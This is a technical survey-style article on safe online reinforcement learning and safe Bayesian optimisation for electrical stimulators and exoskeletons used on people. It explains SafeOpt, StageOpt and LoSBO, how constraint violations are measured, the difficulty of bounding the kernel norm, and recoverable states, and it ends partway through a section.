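# Safe online reinforcement learning on the human body when the safety limits are unknown

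## Learning by trial on a person whose limits are not known

Safe online reinforcement learning on the human body is a problem in both machine learning and rehabilitation engineering. It concerns exoskeletons, powered prostheses and nerve or muscle stimulators that improve their own settings by trial on the person using them. A bad trial can hurt that person. Safety limits differ between people and are often unknown before the trials begin.

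Functional electrical stimulation can help a paralysed hand grip by sending short pulses of current through electrodes on the skin of the forearm into the muscles that close the fingers. More current recruits more muscle fibres and gives a firmer grip, so a program that scores each trial by grip strength will tend to increase the current, but the grip measurement doesn't show where pain begins. *Functional electrical stimulation therapy for restoration of motor function* (Marquez-Chin and Popovic, 2020) explains that clinicians setting the current by hand raise it in the smallest steps the device allows and note three values: the lowest current the person can feel, the lowest that visibly contracts the muscle, and the highest the person can tolerate without discomfort.

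*A Compositional Calibration Framework for Multi-Channel Functional Electrical Stimulation* (Stefanel, Landra and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version of the procedure for single finger movements. An operator starts at 4 mA and adds 2 mA at a time, with two seconds of stimulation and four of rest, until the finger moves as intended or the person reports discomfort. In thirteen healthy volunteers, the final currents ranged from 4 to 14 mA. When five of them returned for a second session, the currents they needed had shifted by 2 to 4 mA. Four of the thirteen reported some pain or discomfort. If a program chose each current instead of the operator, calibration would become a learning problem with a safety limit.

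### Policies, budgets and settings

Reinforcement learning finds good behaviour by trial and error. At each step a controller observes a state (such as the position of the fingers and how tired the muscle is), takes an action (such as setting the current for the next two seconds) and receives a reward, a number that is high when the result is good. The policy is the rule for choosing an action from what the controller observes, and the aim is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Much of this learning takes place in simulation, where a failed trial hurts no one. Online learning takes place on the real system while it is in use, which here means on the person. It requires exploration, which is trying actions with uncertain effects in order to learn about them. Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) point out in *A human-centered safe robot reinforcement learning framework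 with interactive behaviors* that a learner with no model of its surroundings cannot avoid a destructive action until it has tried that action or a similar one.

Researchers usually write the safety requirement into the problem as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, the form that Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, take as standard. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, a reward r(s, a) and a cost c(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. For an episode of H steps, such as one therapy session, the task is to find the policy π that solves

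maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

where t runs over the steps and E is the average over all the sessions that π might produce. For the stimulator, r could be grip force, c the discomfort of each burst, and d the total discomfort allowed per session. A problem with several kinds of harm has several costs, each with its own budget.

Much of the evidence from human subjects comes from Bayesian optimisation, which is simpler than reinforcement learning because it has no state. A program picks a setting x, the person tries it, and the program records how well it worked. A statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, then predicts the result of every untested setting together with an uncertainty, and the program uses both to choose the next test. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Zhuang and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes reinforcement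 learning from Bayesian optimisation by whether decisions "cause state transitions". The study used such a method to choose spinal stimulation for a patient with tetraplegia. Its problem is to maximise an unknown f(x) while keeping every unknown safety function gᵢ(x) above its threshold hᵢ.

Leaving out the state makes the algorithms simpler and the guarantees stronger, but it treats 10 mA in the first minute and 10 mA in the fortieth as the same trial, although the muscle is fresh in one and tired in the other. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the patient's condition and response to stimulation do not improve, and they name safe reinforcement learning as the setting that could drop this assumption. A good result from Bayesian optimisation on a patient therefore provides little evidence about a controller whose actions change what will be safe later, because the method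 chooses settings as if the body's response stayed the same.

### What can be unknown about a limit

The phrase "unknown constraint" covers three situations that call for different remedies.

In one case, the safety limit is known but the effect of an action is not. Suppose a surgeon allows a recovering knee no more than 20% of its maximal voluntary force. *Knee extensor force production and discomfort during neuromuscular electrical stimulation of quadriceps* (Flodin, Mikkelsen and Ackermann, 2022) reports that the current needed to reach 20% by stimulating the thigh varied about twofold among eleven healthy people, from roughly 30 to 60 mA. The surgeon's limit is fixed, but the current that reaches it has to be found on each leg. Most work on safe reinforcement learning assumes this situation. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024)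 describes seven common ways of writing a safety constraint, and in all seven the threshold is given as part of the problem.

The body's safety limit can vary from person to person. Flodin and colleagues raised the current until each participant wanted to stop, and the highest tolerated value ranged from 36 to 125 mA. The current at which participants first reported discomfort ranged from 10 to 45 mA, so 40 mA was more than one participant could tolerate but caused another no discomfort. The risks are greater in the brain. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* reports that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, and that sensitivity differs between patients. Theoretical work has begun to cover thresholds that the learner must estimate. In *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*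 (2026), the threshold is random, and the learner estimates its average from experience, along with the rewards and costs. This is closer to clinical conditions, but on a leg the learner would find out most about the threshold by applying a current very near it.

Finally, some harm can be detected only through what the person reports. A dynamometer can measure knee force, but no instrument measures discomfort, so Flodin and colleagues asked participants to rate it from 0 to 10 at every level of current. Participants gave up at ratings anywhere between 5 and 10, so no single number on the scale marked the stopping point for everyone. In *A multi-pad electrode based functional electrical stimulation system for restoration of grasp*, the program steps through electrode pads and currents automatically and judges the grasp from sensors, while the user can skip a pad that causes discomfort or stop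 the stimulation. This safeguard depends on the user feeling the current. Spinal cord injury can take away sensation as well as movement, so some of the people with the most to gain from a stimulator may be unable to report discomfort.

### Counting violations

Researchers measure how badly a learner breaks a limit in several ways, and how much harm can occur despite a good score depends on the measure. Let Cₖ be the expected total cost of the policy used in session k, and suppose that over ten sessions Cₖ alternates between 3 units above the budget d and 3 units below it.

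| Measure | Definition | The ten sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[ Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d for one policy | A policy drawn at random from the ten meets the limit exactly |
| Signed cumulative violation | Σₖ (Cₖ − d) | 0 |
| Cumulative positive violation | Σₖ max(0, Cₖ − d) | 15 |
| Per-step limit with high probability | P( c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ at every step ) ≥ 1 − δ | Session totals do not settle it |

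The signed sum is 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 and so on, which comes to 0. The positive sum counts only the five sessions over the limit, so it comes to 15. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses the same alternating pattern to show that an algorithm can score perfectly on the signed sum while being unsafe every second episode. The pattern also arises in practice. A popular family of algorithms multiplies the cost by a penalty weight, which it raises after a session over the limit and lowers after a session under it, and the policy then tends to swing from one side of the limit to the other. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) calls the loophole "error cancellations", and its analysis of these penalty-based methods covers only the signed sum, which permits them. The signed sum is still used, although it is the weaker measure. *Rate-Optimal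 Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) has its main result for the signed sum and an extension for the positive one.

The signed sum of violations is close to useless here because it lets a gentle session cancel a painful one, which no patient would accept. The positive sum is better because it counts only the amounts over the limit, but it gives the same total of 15 units for five sessions at 3 over and one session at 15 over, even though it may be that only the single session would tear something.

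An expected total has a different weakness, because it averages over good and bad outcomes and can hide rare, severe harm. A policy that causes no harm in 99 sessions and 100 units of harm in the next has an expected harm of 1 per session. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) proves that its learner satisfies its "hard constraints" in every episode with high probability, provided it starts from a policy known to be safe with some margin. These constraints limit only the expected harm of the episode. One of the paper's algorithms stays within the limit by choosing at random between the safe policy and a new one that may not be safe. Suppose the limit is 4, the safe policy's expected harm is 2 and the cautious estimate for the new policy is 12. The algorithm then picks the safe policy with probability (12 − 4)/(12 − 2) = 0.8, and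 the expected harm is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 4. This satisfies the constraint, but in about one session out of five the person receives a treatment that may do three times as much harm as the limit allows. The meaning of "hard" also varies between papers. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* uses it for the positive sum, which can be well above zero.

A per-step limit applies to each burst of current separately. If ten bursts share a discomfort budget of 20, nine rated 1 and one rated 10 would total 19 and stay within budget, so only a per-step limit would catch the tenth. Sui and colleagues prove a per-step guarantee: with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting tested during the safe expansion stage is on the right side of its threshold. If δ is 0.05 and the assumptions hold, up to one patient in twenty might still receive at least one unsafe setting.

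The two families are connected. Wachi and colleagues note that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If each unsafe step counts as 1 and the expected total for a session is held to 0.05, the chance of any unsafe step in that session is at most 5%. A limit that low leaves very little room to explore, but it is roughly as strict as it should be for an injury that happens once and lasts.

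### How a body differs from a test bench

An engineer can return a robot arm to its starting position and run the trial again. CMDP theory relies on this kind of reset, since each episode usually begins from the same initial state or distribution of states. A person cannot be reset this way, because the effects of earlier sessions can carry over into later ones.

Muscles tire within a session. Marquez-Chin and Popovic report that higher pulse frequencies give stronger contractions but faster fatigue, and that clinicians therefore often keep to 20–25 pulses a second for people with spinal cord injury. Tolerance also changes. In the single case described in *Brain-Computer Interface Priming for Cervical Transcutaneous Spinal Cord Stimulation Therapy*, the participant could take around 10 mA more after ten minutes of stimulation than at the start, in the vast majority of sessions. In *Tolerance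 and Physiological Correlates of Neuromuscular Electrical Stimulation in COPD*, the current used by twenty patients with chronic lung disease rose by an average of 12 mA between the second session and the eighth, but individual increases ranged from 0.5 to 41 mA, and four patients could not raise it at all. The best setting may also shift with disease progression and daily rhythms, so Fleming, Pont Sanchis and colleagues (2023), in *From dawn till dusk*, built a version of Bayesian optimisation that tracks a moving optimum. A rise in tolerance only makes the old limit too cautious, but a fall can make a setting unsafe even though the program has recorded it as safe.

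Data are scarce. Stefanel and colleagues counted 552 ways of placing two electrodes on a 24-cell forearm grid. With the six currents between 4 and 14 mA and the seven pulse widths in their protocol, that makes 23,184 settings. Trying each one for six seconds on a single finger would take almost 39 hours, not counting the time to move the electrodes. Real studies run far fewer trials. Sui and colleagues ran 564 on their patient in ten weeks. In the clinical experiment of *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024), staff first recorded 132 trials with the usual therapy settings as starting data for the algorithm.

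The measurements are also noisy, which can mislead the search. The simulations in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* show that standard methods do poorly when the effect of stimulation is small, as it is in most neurological and psychiatric uses. The model was too uncertain at the edges of the range of settings, one of which is normally the highest current, so the program kept testing at those edges.

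Some mistakes also cannot be undone. Marquez-Chin and Popovic warn that stimulating the muscles around an unhealed fracture may displace the bone, and that pulses that push charge in only one direction may damage the tissue under the electrode. A simulator can restart after either mistake, but the damage to a patient may be permanent, and no later learning makes up for it.

### The term "safe exploration"

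The term "safe exploration" began with the problem of avoiding irreversible damage to a gas turbine. *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) sought a way for a learner to run on industrial plant without wrecking it. The paper calls a transition fatal if its reward falls below a set threshold, and a state supercritical if no policy starting there can guarantee avoiding a fatal transition. Ordinary exploration, which picks some actions at random, will eventually cause a fatal transition. To prevent this, the method combines an estimate, learned from data, of the worst reward that would follow an action with a backup policy that can return the system to safety from any critical state.

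Their simulated turbine shows why the current reading is a poor guide to danger. More fuel gives more power but can set off a humming in the combustion chamber, and at each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level. If an operator at a fuel level of 0.95 starts cutting at once, by the permitted 0.05 a step, the humming still multiplies by 1.8, then 1.7, then 1.6, and grows almost eighteenfold before it levels off. In many of the simulation's states, the current reward looks fine even though failure can no longer be avoided.

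In their 2012 work on safe exploration, Moldovan and Abbeel dropped the common assumption that a learner can get from any state to any other, and instead required that it be able to return to its safe starting state. The term then spread beyond reinforcement learning. In 2015, *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* applied it to choosing measurements on combustion engines and turbines, and Sui and colleagues used it for Bayesian optimisation, where there are settings to avoid but no states to get trapped in. In 2016 Turchetta and colleagues brought the Gaussian-process approach back to Markov decision processes, and required that the learner be able to recover from every state it visits. By then "safe exploration" could mean only keeping to settings that are probably harmless, or it could also mean avoiding states with no way out. The narrower meaning is often enough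 for a stimulator tuning its current, but an exoskeleton in mid-stride needs the wider one, because a step that breaks no limit can still make its wearer fall.

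## Theory: widening a set of settings known to be safe

A stimulator that only has to avoid harmful currents can start at one the person already tolerates and work outwards. After each trial, the program works out which nearby currents must also be harmless, adds them to a list and takes its next trial from that list. It needs a cautious estimate of how safe each tested current is, and a limit on how much worse a neighbouring current could be. Proofs show that, given both, the program will very probably never try a harmful current. The main dispute is whether anyone can know the numbers the proofs depend on.

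### The Gaussian process and its bounds

Let f(x) be the safety margin at a current of x, such as the highest discomfort rating the therapist allows minus the rating the person gives. With this definition, a margin below 0 means too much pain. The program gets only noisy readings of f, since a person may rate the same pulse 3 on one trial and 4 on the next.

A Gaussian process predicts the margin at currents that nobody has tried. Its main ingredient is the kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how closely the margins at two settings should agree. A common choice is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2r²), which equals 1 when the settings coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length scale r fixes how quickly it falls. After t trials, the predicted margin μₜ(x) and its variance σₜ²(x) are

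μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

σₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ is the list of readings, kₜ(x) is the list of kernel values between x and each tested setting, Kₜ is the table of kernel values among the tested settings, σ² is the noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The prediction is a weighted sum of the readings.

With r = 0.5 mA, σ² = 0.25 and a single reading of 2 at 1.0 mA, the formulas predict 2/1.25 = 1.6 at 1.0 mA, with a standard deviation of 0.45. The prediction falls to 0.97 at 1.5 mA, with a standard deviation of 0.84, and to 0.22 at 2.0 mA, with a standard deviation of 0.99. The values at 2.0 mA are close to the mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1 that the model uses wherever it has no data.

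The variance depends only on which settings were tried, not on the readings. Readings far from the predictions therefore leave the program's estimated uncertainty the same as readings close to them would, unless the program also re-estimates the kernel or the noise.

The confidence bounds lie β standard deviations either side of the prediction:

lₜ(x) = μₜ(x) − βσₜ(x) and uₜ(x) = μₜ(x) + βσₜ(x)

With β = 2, the lower bound in the example is 0.7 at 1.0 mA and −0.7 at 1.5 mA, so the program would accept 1.0 mA, which it has tested, and reject 1.5 mA. For a safety proof, β must be large enough that the true margin lies between the bounds at every setting and after every trial simultaneously, which is a much stronger requirement than having the bounds hold for one current after one trial.

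### SafeOpt

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on these bounds. The user supplies a finite list of settings, a kernel, a safety threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L (the steepest slope f can have) and a safe seed S₀. The seed is necessary because the model starts with a mean of 0 and wide bounds everywhere, so no setting qualifies as safe before the first trial. Each round has five steps.

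1. Compute the bounds at every setting, and keep the old bound wherever it was tighter than the new one.
2. Update the safe set. A setting x′ belongs to Sₜ if some x already in the safe set satisfies lₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h.
3. Find the expanders, which are the safe settings where a good result could enlarge the safe set. For an expander x, uₜ(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h holds for at least one x′ outside Sₜ.
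4. Find the possible maximisers, which are the safe settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
5. Among the expanders and possible maximisers, test the setting with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the margin must stay at or above 0 and changes by at most 5 points per mA. After some trials at 1.0 mA, the lower bound on the margin there is 4. At worst, the margin would reach 0 after another 4/5 = 0.8 mA, so every current up to 1.8 mA joins the safe set. Trials at 1.8 mA then give a lower bound of 2.5, which extends the safe set to 2.3 mA. At 2.3 mA the lower bound is only 1, so the safe set grows to 2.5 mA. The steps shrink as the margin does, and if the settings on the list are 0.1 mA apart, growth stops once the lower bound at the edge drops below 0.5.

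The expander rule uses the same arithmetic with the upper bound. If the upper bound at 1.8 mA is 4.5, a result that high could certify currents up to 2.7 mA. The edge of the safe set is now 2.3 mA, so another trial at 1.8 mA may be worth running.

All of this depends on the margin falling by at most 5 points per mA. If it can fall by 10 points per mA, the first step to 1.8 mA could take the person to a margin of 4 − 10 × 0.8 = −4. The program could not have predicted this from its data, because it had no readings above 1.0 mA.

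In step 1, the program always keeps the tighter bound, so a lower bound can rise but never fall, and a setting that enters the safe set stays there. SafeOpt therefore cannot withdraw an approved current when the person's tolerance falls. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) reviews versions of Bayesian optimisation that discount or delete old readings for this reason.

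### StageOpt

SafeOpt maximises the same function, f, that it must keep above the threshold. In therapy, the benefit and the safety measure usually differ. For example, the aim may be grip strength while the limit concerns pain. StageOpt, which Sui and colleagues used in their 2018 spinal stimulation study, models the benefit and each safety measure with a separate Gaussian process. A setting enters the safe set only if it passes the slope test for every safety measure.

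The algorithm also works in two stages. In the expansion stage, it tests only expanders, picking the one whose safety it is least certain about. Staff could ask the patient only about comfort during this stage, without measuring grip. The stage ends when the gap between the bounds is smaller than a tolerance ε at every expander. In the optimisation stage, the algorithm looks for the best setting in the finished safe set by testing whichever one has the highest upper bound on benefit.

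Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt on random functions over a 25 by 25 grid of settings, using 30 combinations of functions, ten seeds for each and 100 tests per run. StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and it found good settings sooner. A patient may still not prefer StageOpt, because throughout the expansion stage it chooses tests for what they reveal about safety, regardless of whether they help.

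Both algorithms have a version without a Lipschitz constant, for cases where nobody can estimate one. In this version, a setting counts as safe if its own lower bound clears the threshold, so safety depends entirely on the choice of β.

### What the theorems guarantee

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt both tests only settings that meet the threshold and, after some number of tests t*, recommends a setting within ε of the best one reachable from the seed. StageOpt has a matching safety theorem for its expansion stage. Its other theorem guarantees, also with probability at least 1 − δ, that the optimisation stage finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best in the expanded safe set.

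The proofs assume that the seed really is safe and that f is never steeper than L. The noise must average out to zero and must not produce extreme readings too often. Finally, f must belong to the family of functions that the kernel can generate, and its norm in that family must be at most a known number B. The norm measures how large and how uneven a function is in the eyes of the kernel. It enters the formula that StageOpt uses for the width of its bounds:

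βₜ = B + σ√(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

Here γₜ₋₁ is the most information that t − 1 tests could give about f. SafeOpt's older formula puts the bounds √(2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ)) standard deviations either side of the prediction, with B now limiting the square of the norm. For the tenth test, with δ = 0.05, γ = 5 and B = 1, that is about 470 standard deviations, which would rule out every untested setting. With a noise variance of 0.1, StageOpt's formula gives 2.3 for the same values, which is narrow enough for a program to use.

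The probability in these theorems is over the noise in the readings, with the person held fixed. The guarantee therefore does not apply to a patient whose safety function breaks the assumptions, no matter how many other patients satisfy them.

The two halves of the guarantee also differ in practical value. StageOpt's expansion theorem covers the smallest t* for which

t*/(β²γ) ≥ C(N + 1)/ε², with C = 8/ln(1 + σ⁻²)

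where N is the number of reachable settings. With one safety measure, 50 reachable settings, ε = 0.5 and the values above, t* exceeds 18,000, and the real figure is higher still because γ grows with the number of tests. The patient in the StageOpt trial had 564. So the theorem has little to offer a clinician about how soon the search will finish. Its safety half is more useful, since it applies from the first test.

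### Safe settings that the seed cannot reach

Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best safe setting overall. A learner that can measure f to within ε at any setting in a known safe set S can certify a new setting x as safe only if some x′ in S satisfies f(x′) − ε − L·|x′ − x| ≥ h. It can add all such settings to S and repeat until nothing new qualifies. No algorithm with that accuracy can certify any other setting without testing it first, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt with the best setting in this reachable set.

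Suppose an electrode is comfortable near the wrist and near the elbow but painful over a nerve in between. A program that starts at the wrist will never try the elbow, even if the elbow gives a far better grip. A long stretch of harmless positions can also stop the expansion if the margin there is too small. This happens, for example, at a margin of 0.6 when positions are one step apart, the slope limit is 0.5 points per step and ε = 0.2.

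*GoSafe* (2021) presents a method for crossing such gaps in systems whose state changes during a trial. The program monitors the state while it runs an untested policy, and switches to a known backup policy before the state reaches a point where the backup could no longer keep the system within the limits. The learner can therefore try policies far from any it has certified as safe. *GoSafe* tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a freely swinging pendulum at its end.

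On the human body, safety depends on the backup. A stimulator whose only hazard is discomfort has a good backup because it can cut the current. An exoskeleton may have no good backup in mid-stride, since removing the assistance could cause a fall.

Another remedy uses the fact that, for many treatments, a higher dose is never safer. Losalka and Scarlett (2024), in *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints*, study an unknown harm g(s, x) that rises with s for every x and must stay at or below a limit. Their main example is a drug trial in which s is the dose of one drug and x the doses of others. For a stimulator, s could be the current and x the position of the electrode. They assume that s = 0 is safe for every x, so each electrode position has its own safe starting point and the search can still reach positions beyond a painful one. Clinicians rely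 on the same idea when they move an electrode and start again from a low current.

For each position, the M-SafeOpt algorithm finds the highest current whose upper bound on harm is within the limit, then calculates whether a higher current could be worthwhile. Suppose the limit is 6, and at the highest approved current of 10 mA the lower bound on harm is 4. If harm rises by at least 0.5 per mA, the current cannot safely go above 14 mA. If the benefit at 10 mA is at most 3 and rises by no more than 0.2 per mA, the benefit of a higher safe current is at most 3.8. Once another position has a guaranteed benefit of 4, and no current already approved at this position could match it, the algorithm drops this position and spares the patient further tests there.

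This saving allows Losalka and Scarlett to prove that the regret grows more slowly than the number of tests, so the average loss per test shrinks towards zero. This matters in therapy, where each test is also part of the treatment. SafeOpt's theorem covers only the final recommendation, and the algorithm may test many poor settings while widening the safe set.

This requires knowing more in advance: norm bounds for benefit and harm, a ceiling on how fast benefit rises, and a floor on how fast harm rises. Discomfort does not meet the last requirement. The people Flodin and colleagues stimulated reported none at low currents, so their ratings were flat at first. A flat stretch undermines the regret guarantee but not the safety guarantee, which uses only the upper bound on harm, though that bound still depends on the norm.

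### The norm that nobody can measure

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) object in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that users of these algorithms have no way to find B. For a kernel with a length scale of 0.5 mA, a margin that falls from 1 to −1 over 0.5 mA has a norm of at least 2.3. If the same fall happens within 0.1 mA, the norm is at least 10. Readings from the gentle part of the curve do not distinguish the two cases. Fiedler and colleagues review the known mathematical expressions for the norm and find none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper limit. Several can give only lower limits.

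A very large guess for B widens the bounds so much that no setting outside the seed qualifies as safe, so the program never leaves the seed.

In practice, programmers have avoided the problem by fixing β at a small constant. Fiedler and colleagues list published programs with β = 2, 3 and 4, including *GoSafe* with 3, and they knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a β from the theory. None of those programs had the guarantee that its paper proved. In the formula, β is never smaller than B, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a β above 10, which is at least five times the most common choice of 2.

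To see whether this causes harm or only invalidates a proof, they first tested the bounds alone. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets of 100 readings from each. With β = 2, the true function fell outside its bounds in 27% of the data sets on average, but the rate varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 39 percentage points.

They then ran the algorithms themselves, again on 100 functions with a norm of 10. They did 10,000 runs of 20 tests on each function. In the table, final performance is the recommended setting's value on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the best possible value (100%).

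| Version | Runs with a violation | The same, for the worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

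The worst-function column matters most for medicine. If each function were a patient, the shortcut would look tolerable on average, breaking the limit in about one run in 25. But for one patient it would break the limit in more than a quarter of runs, and nothing measured beforehand would identify that patient. The rows for B = 10 and B = 20 show the downside of caution. Even if a user somehow knew the exact norm, the program would not start in three runs out of ten.

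These are artificial functions of a single variable, so the percentages don't carry over to clinical use. But the experiment shows that the shortcut can fail badly even when the program has the correct kernel and a valid slope limit. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that nobody can currently ensure the practical safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms as long as they depend on a norm bound.

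A user also can't tune β by trial and error. Fiedler and colleagues stress that the algorithm is meant for situations where no failure is acceptable from the first test onwards, and injuring a patient while tuning β would be such a failure.

### LoSBO

Their reply is an algorithm named Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO. It takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. Suppose a test at xₜ gives the reading yₜ, the noise in any reading is never larger than E, and f is never steeper than L. LoSBO then adds every setting x for which

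yₜ − E − L·|xₜ − x| ≥ h

The true value f(xₜ) is at least yₜ − E, and moving to x can lower it by at most L·|xₜ − x|, so f(x) is at least h. This proof uses no probability, so if both limits are correct, the algorithm never tests an unsafe setting. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to test next, but a poor choice of β now only slows the search.

In the stimulator example, a reading of 5 at 1.0 mA with E = 1 leaves a margin of at least 4, which at 5 points per mA again certifies currents up to 1.8 mA. SafeOpt can test 1.0 mA ten times and average out the noise, but LoSBO subtracts the full E from every reading, however many times the test is repeated. If comfort ratings vary by two points from one trial to the next, setting E = 2 shortens every step by 0.4 mA. No E is strictly correct if the noise follows a normal distribution, because that distribution has no largest value.

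LoSBO's score in the table shows only how it behaves when its assumption holds, because Fiedler and colleagues measured the steepest slope of each test function and set LoSBO's slope limit 10% above it. SafeOpt had the same limit, so the comparison between the algorithms is fair. Fiedler and colleagues do not prove that LoSBO will explore well, and they suspect that it does not in some odd cases, although they encountered none.

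The argument for LoSBO is that engineers can understand a slope. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a detailed simulation, which is reasonable for a motor but harder for a person. Current tolerance varies so widely between people that an L valid for everyone has to fit the most sensitive user, which slows the search for everyone else. With a lower bound of 4, an L of 10 points per mA certifies a step of 0.4 mA, while an L of 5 would allow 0.8 mA. The program can't learn L safely as it goes either, because finding the steepest part of the curve means testing there.

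SafeOpt and LoSBO also both search a grid of settings, which grows rapidly as parameters are added. Five stimulation parameters with 20 levels each already make 3.2 million combinations, and Fiedler and colleagues consider such algorithms impractical beyond about three parameters. They therefore added a version of LoSBO that searches without a grid and keeps the same safety proof. Most experiments on real hardware tune few parameters anyway. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers on physical machines, and the great majority adjusted fewer than ten.

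### Estimating the missing bounds from data

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) objects that LoSBO's noise and slope limits are also unknown, and that a slope limit is about as hard to estimate as a norm. It favors keeping the norm and estimating it as the data come in.

After each test, their program generates 1,000 random functions that pass near all the readings so far and computes the norm of each. It uses a statistical rule to discard some of the largest norms, then takes the largest remaining one as its value for B. B is high at first because the random functions differ greatly when there are few readings, and it falls as more readings make the functions more alike. A neural network supplies a second estimate as a precaution, but the proof doesn't depend on it.

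They tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with known norms, and it was too low for two of them. In a one-dimensional search on a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt with B = 25 explored too slowly to find the best setting within its budget, and with B = 1 it tested unsafe settings. The new algorithm found the best setting without testing any unsafe ones. It also made 30 safe adjustments to the controller of a real pendulum.

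At the values used in the experiments, the accompanying theorem guarantees with 99% confidence that all tests are safe with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. That permits an unsafe test in about one run in nine, which would be hard to justify when testing on a person. The theorem also assumes that the norm of the true function behaves like one more draw from the same source as the norms of the 1,000 random functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that no one has access to the source of functions in nature, and that generating the random functions amounts to a prior belief about f. The user therefore has to trust a guess about which functions are likely, instead of guessing B directly. If a patient's discomfort rises more abruptly than the random functions do, the estimate of B can still be too low.

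The method also computes norms for small regions around the tested settings, which is promising for use on the human body. A function often changes most sharply where it becomes unsafe, so the norm estimate can be lower in the flatter region near the seed, which lets the search move faster there. But the same pattern calls for caution near the limit, because the readings collected so far come from the part of the curve that least resembles what lies ahead.

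*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) extends safe optimisation to several kinds of noise and uses the norm itself to limit how fast f can change, so it needs no separate Lipschitz constant. It also criticises the practice of fixing β. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) still starts from a safe seed but builds its safe set from a different kind of uncertainty bound. It proves safety for each iteration separately, so the chance of at least one unsafe test can grow as tests add up. If each test had an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe test in 50 would be about 39%.

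Tokmak and Fiedler, who had disagreed over LoSBO, have since worked together on estimating the norm. The smoothest curve through a finite set of readings never has a larger norm than the true function, so finite data generally give an underestimate, which is the dangerous direction for an error. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) addresses this by measuring the function on finer and finer grids, tracking how the norm of the fitted curve rises, and extrapolating to the value it would reach on an infinitely fine grid. The theory behind the extrapolation assumes the function is somewhat smoother than the kernel alone requires.

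The method also needs noise-free readings and access to the function that is already safe. A computer model of a limb can supply both but a living patient can supply neither, so the method could help choose B only for a simulated patient. Wenzel and colleagues write that no general solution to the problem exists yet.

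## Theory: limiting violations when actions have later consequences

SafeOpt and similar methods evaluate a setting by what happens while the person tries it, which is not enough when a step that does no harm at the time can lead to a fall later. Safety proofs also exist for this harder problem, but they require far more trials, and most of them limit only the expected harm per session.

### Being able to get back

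Suppose an exoskeleton moves its wearer's leg through the states below, and the therapist has set a limit of 40 degrees on the hip angle.

```
standing (0°)  ⇄  half swing (15°)  ⇄  full swing (30°)  →  overswing (38°)  →  fall
```

When the leg is at full swing, the controller can still pull it back or push on. Once it reaches the overswing, every action ends in a fall. The overswing is at 38 degrees, which breaks no limit, so a controller that checks only the angle would allow it.

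Moldovan and Abbeel in 2012, and Turchetta and colleagues in 2016, closed this gap by requiring a way back to safety. In the diagram, the calculation starts with standing as the only approved state. It then repeatedly adds any state within the limit from which some action leads to an approved state. It adds half swing in the first round and full swing in the second. It never adds the overswing, whose only arrow leads to the fall, so the controller never pushes on from full swing. The way back may take several actions. For example, a walker in mid-stride cannot stop immediately but can finish the step and stand.

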